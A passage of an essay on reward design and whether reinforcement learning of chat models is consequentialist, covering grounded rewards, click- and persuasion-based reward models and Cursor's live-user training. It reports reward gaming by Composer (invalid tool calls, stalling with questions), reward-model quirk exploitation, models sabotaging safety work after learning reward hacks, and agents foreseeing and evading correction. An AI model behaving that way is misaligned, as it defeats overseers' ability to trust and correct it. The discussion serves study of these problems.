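Utilitarians face a similar complaint, that their theory requires people to calculate all the consequences of each act "for every person for all time." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most consequentialists reply that their theory is a standard for which acts are right, not a procedure for deciding what to do. An act can meet the standard even if no one calculates its consequences. A developer can't use this reply, because training software needs a number for each reward, and someone has to decide which consequences to count.

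One possible stopping point, taken from law, is a later voluntary act, which breaks the chain of causation. If someone gives a friend a set of knives and the friend unexpectedly stabs her husband with one, most people would say that the friend caused his death, not the person who gave her the knives. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of consequentialism that counts only the consequences before such a break as worth considering, though no one seems to have developed it. The rule would suit advice poorly, because buying a boiler is a voluntary act, and so nearly everything that makes reply A good or bad would be excluded.

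### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, think that far more rewards should come from measurement. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that language models usually learn from "human prejudgement". For example, an expert judges a health agent's advice without seeing what it does to anyone. Silver and Sutton say this limits performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. If every rater believed that a 15-year-old boiler has to be replaced, B would keep losing no matter how many households it would have saved.

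Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the agent's environment. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be exam results. People can still supply the measurements. For example, someone who reports that a cake was tasty is describing an effect of the recipe, while an expert who only reads the recipe is guessing at that effect. Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short episodes, which would let rewards reflect slow effects. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

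Silver and Sutton's argument about the ceiling is a good one, and their proposal deals directly with observation and delay. It helps less with assigning credit. A user's heart rate may fall because of the assistant's advice, a new job or a change of medication. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trying to reduce global warming could use measured carbon dioxide as its reward, but the effect of one agent's suggestions on the total would be very hard to detect. More trials would help, but there is only one atmosphere to run them on. The agents they describe would also learn a model of the world to plan with. A developer could use such a model to estimate what would have happened without the advice, but this would put a forecast back into the reward.

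They sketch a reward function in which a neural network would select and combine signals to fit the user's goal, based on the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reports of satisfaction would adjust the network over time and correct poor selections of signals.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe motives, agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents of this kind are coming, but objects that their proposal doesn't solve the alignment problem, which he describes as finding a reward function and training set-up that would make a powerful agent try to do what its designers intend. An agent rewarded for a user's fitness might do best by threatening the user into exercising. Byrnes thinks every combination of such signals would lead a sufficiently capable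 agent somewhere dangerous, so choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. Developers can currently fix a bad reward when they notice odd behaviour, but Byrnes expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Rewarding only the next hour's fitness might reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

Byrnes is describing future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, not today's chat models, and he thinks a solution probably exists. The examples also can't establish that every combination of signals is dangerous. But the basic objection applies even to advice about a boiler. Suppose the reward is low spending on heating. A reply that tells the user to switch the boiler off and wear a coat costs nothing, and beats B by £1,100. The saving is real, the developer can measure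 it and compare it with what other households spent, and the result can arrive in time. Yet the advice is terrible, and a human rater would reject it in seconds.

A developer could add the temperature of the house, the user's health and the noise of the new boiler to the reward, but no measurement can determine how much each should count. The user feedback that Silver and Sutton propose would catch the coat advice, since a cold user will complain. It would be much less likely to catch reply A, because a user who is warm and happy with a new boiler has no reason to suspect the old valve.

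## Training that used measured effects on people

Nobody seems to have trained a chat model on people's heating bills, but a few developers have built rewards from what people did after reading a text, such as whether they clicked on an advertisement, changed a political opinion or kept an edit to a program. Using these measured effects could avoid relying on raters' guesses. But a score fitted to some people's reactions to old texts only predicts the reaction to a new one, so in each case it matters whether the reward for a new text was computed from a measured reaction or from a prediction.

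### Clicks on other people's advertisements

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest variations of an advertiser's text for Facebook ads, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. The tool's first model was trained only to imitate example ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained with a reward based on clicks.

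The clicks came from an older tool that let advertisers test several wordings they had written themselves. Within each test, the image, title and target audience stayed the same and only the main text differed. Jiang and colleagues paired the versions and marked the one with the higher click rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. They fitted a reward model to about 7 million pairs, using the same formula developers use for raters' choices.

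Changing only the wording deals with much of the credit problem, because a restaurant may get more clicks than an estate agent whatever the wording. The comparison may be imperfect, because the older tool was searching for the best version during the test, so two versions could have reached somewhat different people.

### How many views it takes

Suppose 3.0% of viewers click on one wording and 3.2% click on another. A common rule of thumb for the number of views each version needs is

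$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the click rate and $d$ is the difference to detect. The measured difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. To detect a real difference four times in five, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none, $d$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 and doubling it gives 15.7, which the rule rounds to 16. With $p = 0.03$ and $d = 0.002$, each version needs about 116,000 views, which would produce roughly 3,500 clicks for one and 3,700 for the other.

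Ten households were enough to tell the boiler replies apart because reply B saved £1,900 on average. The better advertisement gets only two more clicks per thousand views, so detecting that difference takes far more observations.

Jiang and colleagues required only 2,000 views per version. With that few, the 3.2% wording would come out ahead about 64% of the time, so more than a third of the labels on such pairs would be wrong. Many pairs will have had more views or a bigger difference. The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy is better than it first appears, because even a perfect judge of wording would pick the winner only 64% of the time on pairs like this one.

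Noisy labels are still useful in large numbers. Suppose that phrasing an advertisement as a question raises the click rate from 3.0% to 3.2%. A single pair would show this only 64% of the time, but the majority of 100 independent pairs would show it more than 99% of the time. A reward model fitted to millions of pairs can therefore learn which wordings tend to do well across advertisements, though any particular advertisement may be an exception.

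Jiang and colleagues based the reward on click rate as a proxy for the true goal, purchases per view, because they found purchases too sparse to work with. By the same arithmetic, if one click in 30 led to a purchase, detecting the same proportional improvement in purchases would take about 3.6 million views per version.

### What AdLlama's trial measured

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then wrote advertisements, the reward model built from behaviour scored them, and PPO updated the weights, with penalties for length and for drifting from the starting model. The scores rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the text became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore still needed human judgements of the text to decide when to stop training. They checked the model against a small set of these preference judgements and against a second reward model fitted to different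 data.

In AdLlama's training, the score for each new text depended on reactions to earlier advertisements that people had written, just as a reward model fitted to ratings relies on reactions to earlier texts. Facebook users' clicks on AdLlama's own advertisements did not affect the training. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to a single round of offline reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a fixed record without interacting with anyone.

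Meta then ran a ten-week trial, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, that randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to AdLlama or to a model that only imitated examples. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of advertisements. Those with AdLlama got a click rate 6.7% higher (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The estimate is rather imprecise, since its standard error is consistent with an increase of anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, but about the same number of advertisements.

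The AdLlama trial is good evidence that a reward fitted to old clicks can produce text that earns new ones. But it measured the effect of giving advertisers the whole tool, because they chose which suggestions to run and could edit them first. The clicks in the trial were not used to train AdLlama. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the results for machine-written advertisements in later rounds of training, which would make the reward depend on the effects of the model's own text.

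Other developers have also based rewards on user behaviour. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a log of 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. A language model fitted to a sample of this log predicts whether a given user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on a new item. After fitting, the model stays fixed and supplies rewards, as AdLlama's reward model did.

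*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models built to be engaging in live use. Their reward combines scores from networks that predict users' behaviour, based on real conversations, with a score from another network that predicts which reply people would prefer. The preference score is the main part of the reward because the developers could control the quality of the preference data, whereas the behavioural data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

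### Changes of political opinion

A click shows only that a text got someone's attention. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how far a conversation moved someone's opinion, which is closer to Austin's standard example of a perlocutionary effect.

The three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with several statements about an issue from 0 to 100. Most then had a conversation, averaging seven turns and nine minutes, with a model instructed to argue for a particular stance, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Because assignment to the groups was random, the difference between their average final ratings measures the average effect of the conversation.

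The researchers then used 56,283 of the early conversations to fit a reward model. They cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each part how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the participant's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped to prevent overfitting. In the later experiments, the talking model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect:

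```
Fitting:  conversation → change of opinion → reward model
Using:    12 candidate replies → reward model → one reply → participant
```

On the second line, the replies are scored before the participant has read anything, and nobody reads the other 11. The score is therefore a prediction, fitted to measured changes in other people's opinions. It did not update the weights of the model that wrote the replies, so without the selection that model would have written the same kinds of replies as before. The method shows what a reward for persuasion favours, but not what a model would learn from being trained on it.

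The gain from choosing among replies depends on how much they differ in persuasiveness, so choosing among nearly identical replies gains almost nothing, however accurate the scores are. If the replies' real persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the scores correlate with it at $\rho$, the top-scoring reply out of 12 beats the average by about $1.63\,\rho\,\sigma$.

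Selecting replies with a reward model raised the persuasive effect of two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the proprietary models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too consistent for selection to make much difference.

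They also tried changing the weights, by training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the conversations that had moved people furthest beyond what their starting opinions and backgrounds predicted. This barely affected persuasion (+0.26 points, p = 0.23). That may be because an unusually large change in one person's opinion can have more to do with their mood, or with careless use of the scale, than with anything the model wrote, and the models are trained to imitate the conversation either way. A reward model fitted to all the conversations can average out some of that noise, just as AdLlama's reward model did with the noise in clicks.

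### Less accuracy, and effects that fade

The persuasion score did not include accuracy. To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues used one model to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to grade them. On a sample of 198 messages, its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. When the reward model chose the open models' replies, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points, and the conversations contained 1.15 more claims on average.

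The evidence suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than accurate ones. The strongest predictor of persuasion was the number of claims, at about 0.3 points for each additional one. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the study with several universities, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it adds more claims. If so, the inaccuracy was a side effect of choosing replies full of information. In the simulated shop described earlier, by contrast, false claims about products were a direct way to earn a better rating.

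The study also shows how much the timing of a measurement can matter. In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again a month later. This covered ordinary GPT-4o, before any selection by the reward model:

| | Effect straight afterwards | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first set of issues | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Conversation, wider set of issues | 9.0 points | 3.8 points |
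| One 200-word message, first set of issues | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |

A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a few minutes' conversation remained, but the conversation's initial advantage of nearly 3 points over a single written message had almost disappeared. A reward measured immediately afterwards would therefore strongly favour conversation, while one measured a month later would hardly distinguish the two. Nobody knows how much of the 2.32-point gain from the reward model would have lasted, because the researchers ran the follow-up before they built that model.

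Even a perfect measure of lasting persuasion would leave out whether the new opinion was better than the old one. Participants counted as persuaded if they moved towards the stance the experiment had assigned, and the stances were politically balanced overall. Talking someone out of a well-founded view would score as high as talking them into one.

### Live users as the source of reward

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has gone further than Meta or the persuasion researchers: its rewards come from what users do with the output of the model in training. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward given by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$,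 showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Much of what it learned in training was when to make no suggestion. Afterward, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Users would therefore have accepted about the same number as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss.

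This kind of training needs fresh data because REINFORCE and related methods estimate how to improve a model from that model's own actions. Once the weights change, the old records come from a different policy. Cursor therefore had to release each new version to users before collecting data for the next update. Release and collection together took 1.5 to 2 hours.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process at Cursor for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor deploys a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours. The rewards use signals such as whether the user kept an edit and whether they sent a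 dissatisfied follow-up message, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, a tutorial site.

The reward in Composer's training depends on the effects of the text it scores. If Composer had made a different edit, the same user might have deleted it or complained, and the update would have been different. The incentivized episode therefore continues past the model's output, usually by less than an hour, to include what a real user does in response. Composer's training satisfies more of the conditions for a reward on consequences than AdLlama's did, because the effect occurs and the developer observes it in time for the update.

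Jackson and colleagues wanted real users because people are the hardest part of Composer's environment to simulate. A sandbox can closely reproduce the computer on which Composer runs its commands, but simulating the programmer introduces errors.

In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Few companies could detect changes this small. If 10% of interactions led to a complaint, detecting a 3.13% fall in that rate would take about 147,000 interactions with each version, by the same formula as for clicks. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy even with up-to-date data and that training needs large batches to make progress.

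### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

The first loophole involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. The discarded examples produced no updates, so training can't have reinforced the invalid calls directly. Presumably it made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, and invalid calls became more likely as a result because they were the only kind of output that training never penalised. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

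The same thing could happen with boiler advice if a developer scored only the households that reported their bills. A model could then raise its average score by giving advice that leads unhappy households to stop reporting.

The second loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, and it began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Some questions are useful because requests can be ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than editing. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

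Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, and this worked well because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But a programmer who asked Composer to fix a bug and got a question still had the bug, and Composer's reward didn't account for that.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more of a risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward simply gets a higher score, while real users who need to get work done are less forgiving. Each exploit then shows the reward's designers a fault they can fix. This argument has some merit, and Cursor did repair both faults. However, staff discovered Composer's switch to asking questions by monitoring its behaviour. Users may well have been annoyed, but the reward didn't reflect enough of that annoyance to stop the trend. Jackson and colleagues also say that raising the reward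 makes the model better by definition if the reward captures what users want, which it failed to do in both of these cases.

An hour is also a short time for judging a program, because an edit can stay in place either because it is good or because nobody has yet found the security hole in it. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between messages, so that users judge a finished job instead of a single edit. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. It will also cover many more actions. Cursor reported that a run of a later version, Composer 2.5, can extend over hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it increasingly difficult to work out which tokens deserve credit for the result.

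### Measured reactions and real benefits

The three projects differ most in whether the scored text had caused anything by the time it got its score:

| | Source of the signal | Did the scored text cause it? | Time horizon | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Clicks on advertisements that people wrote | No, a reward model predicted it | From seeing an advertisement to clicking | Purchases, and whether buyers were glad of them |
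| Persuasion reward model | Changes of opinion in earlier conversations | No, a reward model predicted it | The end of a conversation | Truth, lasting effects, and whether the new opinion was better |
| Composer | What users did with the model's work | Yes | Usually within an hour | Hidden faults, later maintenance, and effects on anyone but the user |

Composer's training comes closest to rewarding real-world consequences, but its entry in the last column is no shorter than the others. A developer can measure an effect precisely and confirm that the text caused it without learning whether the effect was good for anyone.

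Suppose a boiler company tests two advertisements. The first warns that parts for old boilers are running out and tells people to replace theirs before winter. The second tells them to have the valve checked first. The first gets clicks from 3.2% of viewers and the second from 3.0%, so 100,000 views bring 3,200 clicks and 3,000. Say that one person in ten who clicks then follows the advice. On the earlier figures, replacing the boiler costs a household £950 more than it would have spent without advice, and checking the valve first costs it £950 less:

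| | Clicks | Households that follow the advice | Total effect on their costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it before winter | 3,200 | 320 | £304,000 more |
| Check the valve first | 3,000 | 300 | £285,000 less |

A reward based on clicks prefers the first advertisement. The count is exact and the clicks are real consequences of the wording, yet the ranking is backwards for the people who read it. A heating engineer could have put the two in the right order just by reading them. (The company, which sells boilers, may be quite happy with the clicks.)

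Clicks and ratings fail as reward targets for much the same reason. Both record a reader's reaction to a text, and a false claim about spare parts can win a click as easily as a high rating. It can change a reader's opinion just as easily. Whether a user keeps a code edit is a somewhat better measure, because it also depends on whether the code runs, which wording can't change. The study of human shoppers found that ratings given before people learn the outcome can be a poor guide to it. A click on an advertisement comes even earlier, before the reader has asked any questions about the product.

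## Whether training on reward is consequentialist

When a programmer deletes an edit that Composer made, the reward for that edit can fall. When a household wastes £3,000 on reply A, the reward for A stays at 0.8. People call both kinds of training "consequentialist", and they can mean at least four things by it:

| What the word describes | The claim | A case where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A selection process | Training makes behaviour more or less likely according to its score | Any run with REINFORCE |
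| An evaluation | The score depends on the behaviour's effects in the world | A reward computed from households' bills |
| An agent | The trained model forecasts the effects of its options and chooses by them | A chess program that searches several moves ahead |
| An ethical theory | The model follows the view that results alone make acts right or wrong | A model that breaks a promise whenever that does more good |

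The word "consequentialist" has this range in philosophy too. A consequentialist account of something assesses it by whether it produces good outcomes. McElwee (2020) points out in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* that the thing assessed could be an act, a rule, a motive or a character trait.

Each claim in the table needs its own evidence. A chess program forecasts the effects of its moves but has no views on ethics. A person can accept a consequentialist ethical theory without choosing actions by forecasting their effects, because aiming at a good result is sometimes a poor way to get it. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) gives the example of trying to fall asleep.

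### Reinforcement learners as utilitarians

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) makes an unusually bold version of the claim by calling a reinforcement-learning agent "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian." A hedonistic act utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Roff argues that the learner uses reward to judge what is good, as the utilitarian uses pleasure, and that both look beyond the immediate signal and choose the act they expect to increase the long-run total most.

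Comparing training on reward to consequentialism is useful in one respect. Roff points out that old objections to utilitarianism reappear as problems in AI safety. Training on a poorly specified reward leads a system to commit terrible acts, just as a moral theory with a poor definition of the good recommends them.

But a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure, while the learner in this comparison pursues its own reward. That is closer to ethical egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes as a different theory because it ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent. (Roff's example of act utilitarianism going wrong has the same problem. It is someone who jumps a queue because they think their own time is worth more.)

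Roff also assumes that the trained agent seeks reward. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that textbooks sometimes describe agents this way, attributing the user's specified goal to the agent. They do the same for illustration, treating the reward function as the agent's self-interest. They still conclude that morality would need a separate reward function, because what is best for an agent can be morally wrong.

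Roff's description suits some systems better than others. A program that estimates the future reward of each move and picks the move with the highest estimate chooses by forecast. But a chat model receives no reward while in use, and the standard method doesn't require it to estimate one before it answers.

A forum post, *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, uses "consequentialist" much more broadly: "Evolution is a consequentialist, though a very inefficient one." In this sense, the word covers any process that searches among options and keeps what works, including reinforcement learning and the ordinary gradient descent that trains neural networks. This is a fair description of a selection process. Hares with white winter coats survived better in snow, so white coats became common. But this happened without any hare choosing its coat or anything predicting the snow. A commenter similarly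 objects that an agent could change its behaviour after pain and keep it after pleasure even if everything it did was pure reflex.

The post is more careful about chat models than that quotation suggests. It says there "arguably wasn't much direct consequentialism in the loop" when OpenAI trained ChatGPT, because raters judged whether a suggestion would be harmful without anyone trying it. The post contrasts this with training that scores what happens when a model acts in reality or a simulation. So even an author who calls evolution a consequentialist accepts that a consequentialist selection process can use scores that aren't based on observed effects.

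### Where "outcome" changes its meaning

The tempting argument goes like this:

1. Training makes a behaviour more likely when its outcome is good.
2. The outcome of a behaviour is what it brings about in the world.
3. So training makes a behaviour more likely when it brings about good things in the world.
4. A model trained in this way will choose what to do by the good it expects to bring about.
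5. Anything that chooses in this way follows a consequentialist ethical theory.

Few people would write this inference out in full, but it is easy to make without noticing when the word "outcome" already refers to a finished text, a score and an effect.

The meaning of "outcome" changes between steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is true of reinforcement learning in general only if "outcome" means the score, but in step 2 it means effects. If it means the score throughout, step 3 means only that training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, which is true but is not about effects. If it means effects throughout, step 1 becomes a claim about particular training runs. That claim is roughly true of Composer, at least for effects within an hour, but false of the boiler example, where training favours A even though following A costs the average household £1,900 more than following B.

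One could repair step 1 by saying "expected outcome", since raters may forecast effects. Step 3 would then be about what raters expect.

Steps 4 and 5 also have problems. Step 4 is an inference from how training selects a model to how the model makes choices. Step 5 fails even for people, since someone who picks a birthday present for the pleasure it will give can still think that breaking a promise is wrong no matter how much good it does.

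### A reward for obeying a rule

The selection process reveals little about the evaluation, as a very simple reward shows. Suppose a developer who doesn't want a chatbot to alarm customers sets the reward at −1 for any reply containing the phrase "gas leak" and 0 for any other reply.

Say the model currently uses the phrase in one reply in five, so its average reward is −0.2. With that average as the baseline, REINFORCE gives these results:

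| Reply | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "gas leak" | −1 | −0.8 |
| Doesn't contain it | 0 | +0.2 |

The phrase becomes rarer. The update works the same way as it would if the scores came from heating bills. If training on scores from heating bills involves a consequentialist selection process, then training on these scores does too.

The reward favours replies that follow a rule. Suppose a user writes that their kitchen smells of gas. A reply that says "this may be a gas leak, so leave the house" gets −1, and one that suggests checking the valve gets 0. The first reply might save the user's life, but that does not affect either score.

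| Reward | Does training select replies by score? | Does the score depend on what happens to the household? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's preference | Yes | Only through the rater's forecast |
| Household's bills | Yes | Yes |
| −1 for "gas leak" | Yes | No |

The software scores only compliance with the rule, though the developer may have banned the phrase because of its effects on customers. That would be a consequentialist evaluation of the rule. Rule-utilitarians reason similarly when they judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them. But the developer evaluated the rule once, before training. If the rule turns out to do harm, the scores stay the same until someone changes the rule.

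### Counting the act as part of its outcome

Philosophers reply more seriously that a rule can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes, which they call "consequentializing". James Dreier's recipe, which Brown quotes, is to take the features of an action that are relevant under a theory and "build them into the consequences." If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Schroeder (2017) explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to their own lies.

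The recipe relies on a broad notion of an outcome. Utilitarians have tended to include in an act's outcome only what the act causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now standard to include everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the fact that they performed it. The outcome in which the chatbot writes "gas leak" therefore includes those words, and one can rank it lower just because it includes them.

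The same method works for any reward that depends only on the prompt and the reply. Let $o(x,y)$ be the whole world that results when the model answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$, and define the value of that world as

$$u\big(o(x,y)\big) = r(x,y)$$

Different replies always lead to different worlds, because the worlds differ at least in the reply. Defining a world's value as the reward for the reply that led to it therefore never gives one world two values, and choosing the reply with the highest reward is the same as choosing the outcome with the highest value.

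This makes the claim that "reward evaluates outcomes" defensible, and it has a practical use. Some philosophers recast rules as rankings to apply decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to theories that contain rules. Developers do something similar whenever they turn a rule into a number. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a project that taught the video-game character Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. The rule had to be expressed as a reward before ordinary reinforcement learning could learn it, so the software first inferred rewards from demonstrations of the desired behaviour and then learned to maximise them.

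The definition of $u$ puts no condition on $r$, so it covers the reward based on the household's bills, the ban on "gas leak" and a reward for using an even number of letters. If all of these are consequentialist evaluations, then calling a reward consequentialist doesn't show whether it depends on what happens to users. Making that distinction requires the narrower notion of an outcome, under which only the reward based on bills is effect-dependent.

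Dreier accepts a similar result in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his *In Defense of Consequentializing* treats a theory and its recast, consequentialist version as two ways of writing the same view, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On this view, the distinction between consequentialist ethical theories and others is empty.

Douglas Portmore, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defends a more demanding approach, in which the ranking needs independent support. Suppose Abe could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one himself. Most people think that would be wrong, though two broken promises are worse than one. According to Portmore, Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, and so has reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his. Nothing comparable supports ranking worlds by whether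 a chatbot has written "gas leak". That ranking is derived from the ban, and the ban is the only reason anyone could give for it, so by Portmore's standard this would be a gimmick.

(A related objection goes back to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, who thought that broken promises are bad only because breaking them is wrong. If so, the recast theory gives the right verdicts but explains them backwards.)

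### Brown's three conditions

Brown shows that the recipe does not work for some ethical theories. On Brown's definition, a theory is a form of consequentialism only if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that the right acts are always those that lead to the best available world. Brown proves that this requirement is equivalent to three conditions. Each condition has a counterpart in training.

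One condition is agent neutrality, which requires that any two agents choosing among the same worlds ought to choose the same one. Suppose a support chatbot and a sales chatbot share a conversation, and each loses a point whenever it writes "gas leak" itself. The sales chatbot will write the phrase twice unless the support chatbot writes it once, in which case the sales chatbot won't write it at all.

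| The support chatbot | Its reward under the ban | Its reward if every use in the conversation counted |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the phrase once | −1 | −1 |
| Stays silent | 0 | −2 |

Under the ban, the chatbot earns the most reward by staying silent, even though this leads to more uses of the phrase. So the ban doesn't reward less use of the phrase, even though that is the effect that looks closest to it. The sales chatbot's reward would rank the same two worlds in the opposite order. No single ranking fits both chatbots, although one can still give each its own ranking, as Portmore does with Abe and the others.

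Another condition is that at least one option is always right, which rules out moral dilemmas. A theory with several absolute bans can violate this condition, because every option may break one of them. A reward cannot represent the verdict that every option is wrong. If every sampled reply contains "gas leak", each scores −1, the baseline is also −1, and the update is zero.

Under the remaining condition, dominance, an option that is wrong when another available option is right can't become right in any other situation where both are available. Theories on which an act only has to be good enough can violate this. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of the best alternative. When the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is right. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth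 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right. A developer who rewarded every reply that scored at least 80% of the best in its group would get the same reversal.

Brown's conditions show that consequentialism isn't an empty idea in ethics, but they don't help much in sorting ordinary rewards. When a single model trains on a reward that depends only on the prompt and the reply, the reward meets the conditions whatever it scores. Some reply in any group has the top score, adding a third reply never changes which of two others scores higher, and there is no second agent to disagree with.

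### Scoring results doesn't show that a model pursues them

Even rewarding a model for its real-world effects would not determine how the trained model makes its choices. Alex Turner's forum post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that people misread reward as a statement to the model about how good something is. If a developer rewards a robot for picking up trash, on Turner's account the reward strengthens whatever the network was computing when it did so, such as routines for recognising trash, moving towards it and putting it away. Turner concludes that trained agents won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that reward isn't best understood as a kind of utility function, a measure of how good outcomes are.

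The update rule supports the second conclusion. In REINFORCE, the score affects the network only by multiplying the update. If one developer scored a reply by measuring bills and another by counting letters, and both gave it the same score, they would make the same update. The two rewards can train the model differently only because their scores differ across many replies.

Those patterns may still not be enough to determine how the model chooses. Suppose a developer does reward low household costs, and nearly all the boilers in training have faulty valves. One model has learned a habit of recommending a valve check, while another estimates what each option would cost and recommends the cheapest. They write the same replies and earn the same rewards. Their replies differ only when a user mentions that an engineer replaced the valve last week, because the first model still recommends checking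 it.

If training included many such users, the model that estimates costs would score higher, and training would tend to favour it. Varied and difficult tasks are therefore a reason to expect a consequentialist agent, and probably a better reason than the fact that the reward depends on results.

Turner's first conclusion looks too strong as a prediction about all trained agents. A commenter on a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, objects that the conclusion fails even for simple policy-gradient methods, because of meta-learning. Training can produce a network that itself learns from feedback while its weights stay fixed. The model that had three attempts at MineSweeper did something like this when it changed its play after reading about a failed attempt. Such a network can use information about the reward to adapt its behavior without a weight update for each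 change.

Some direct evidence also comes from a model that Anthropic researchers built for an exercise in finding hidden objectives. The model was meant to try to get high scores from reward models. The researchers had it read documents about reward models' quirks, such as supposedly giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited other quirks that it had only read about. A set of separate habits wouldn't easily explain that, though the researchers had set out to produce this result.

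Other cases arose with less steering. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that had learned about reward hacks from text exploited their training environments. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. This shows that training can produce more than a few harmless routines, but it doesn't prove that the models valued reward for its own sake, since a general readiness to cheat would look similar.

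A model that did pursue its score would be a consequentialist agent, with the score as the consequence it pursued. It would take a household's bills into account only as far as they affected its reward, and they don't affect the reward for reply A.

### Scoring only text doesn't show indifference to the world

Even if the reward in chat training depends only on text, it doesn't follow that the model can care only about text.

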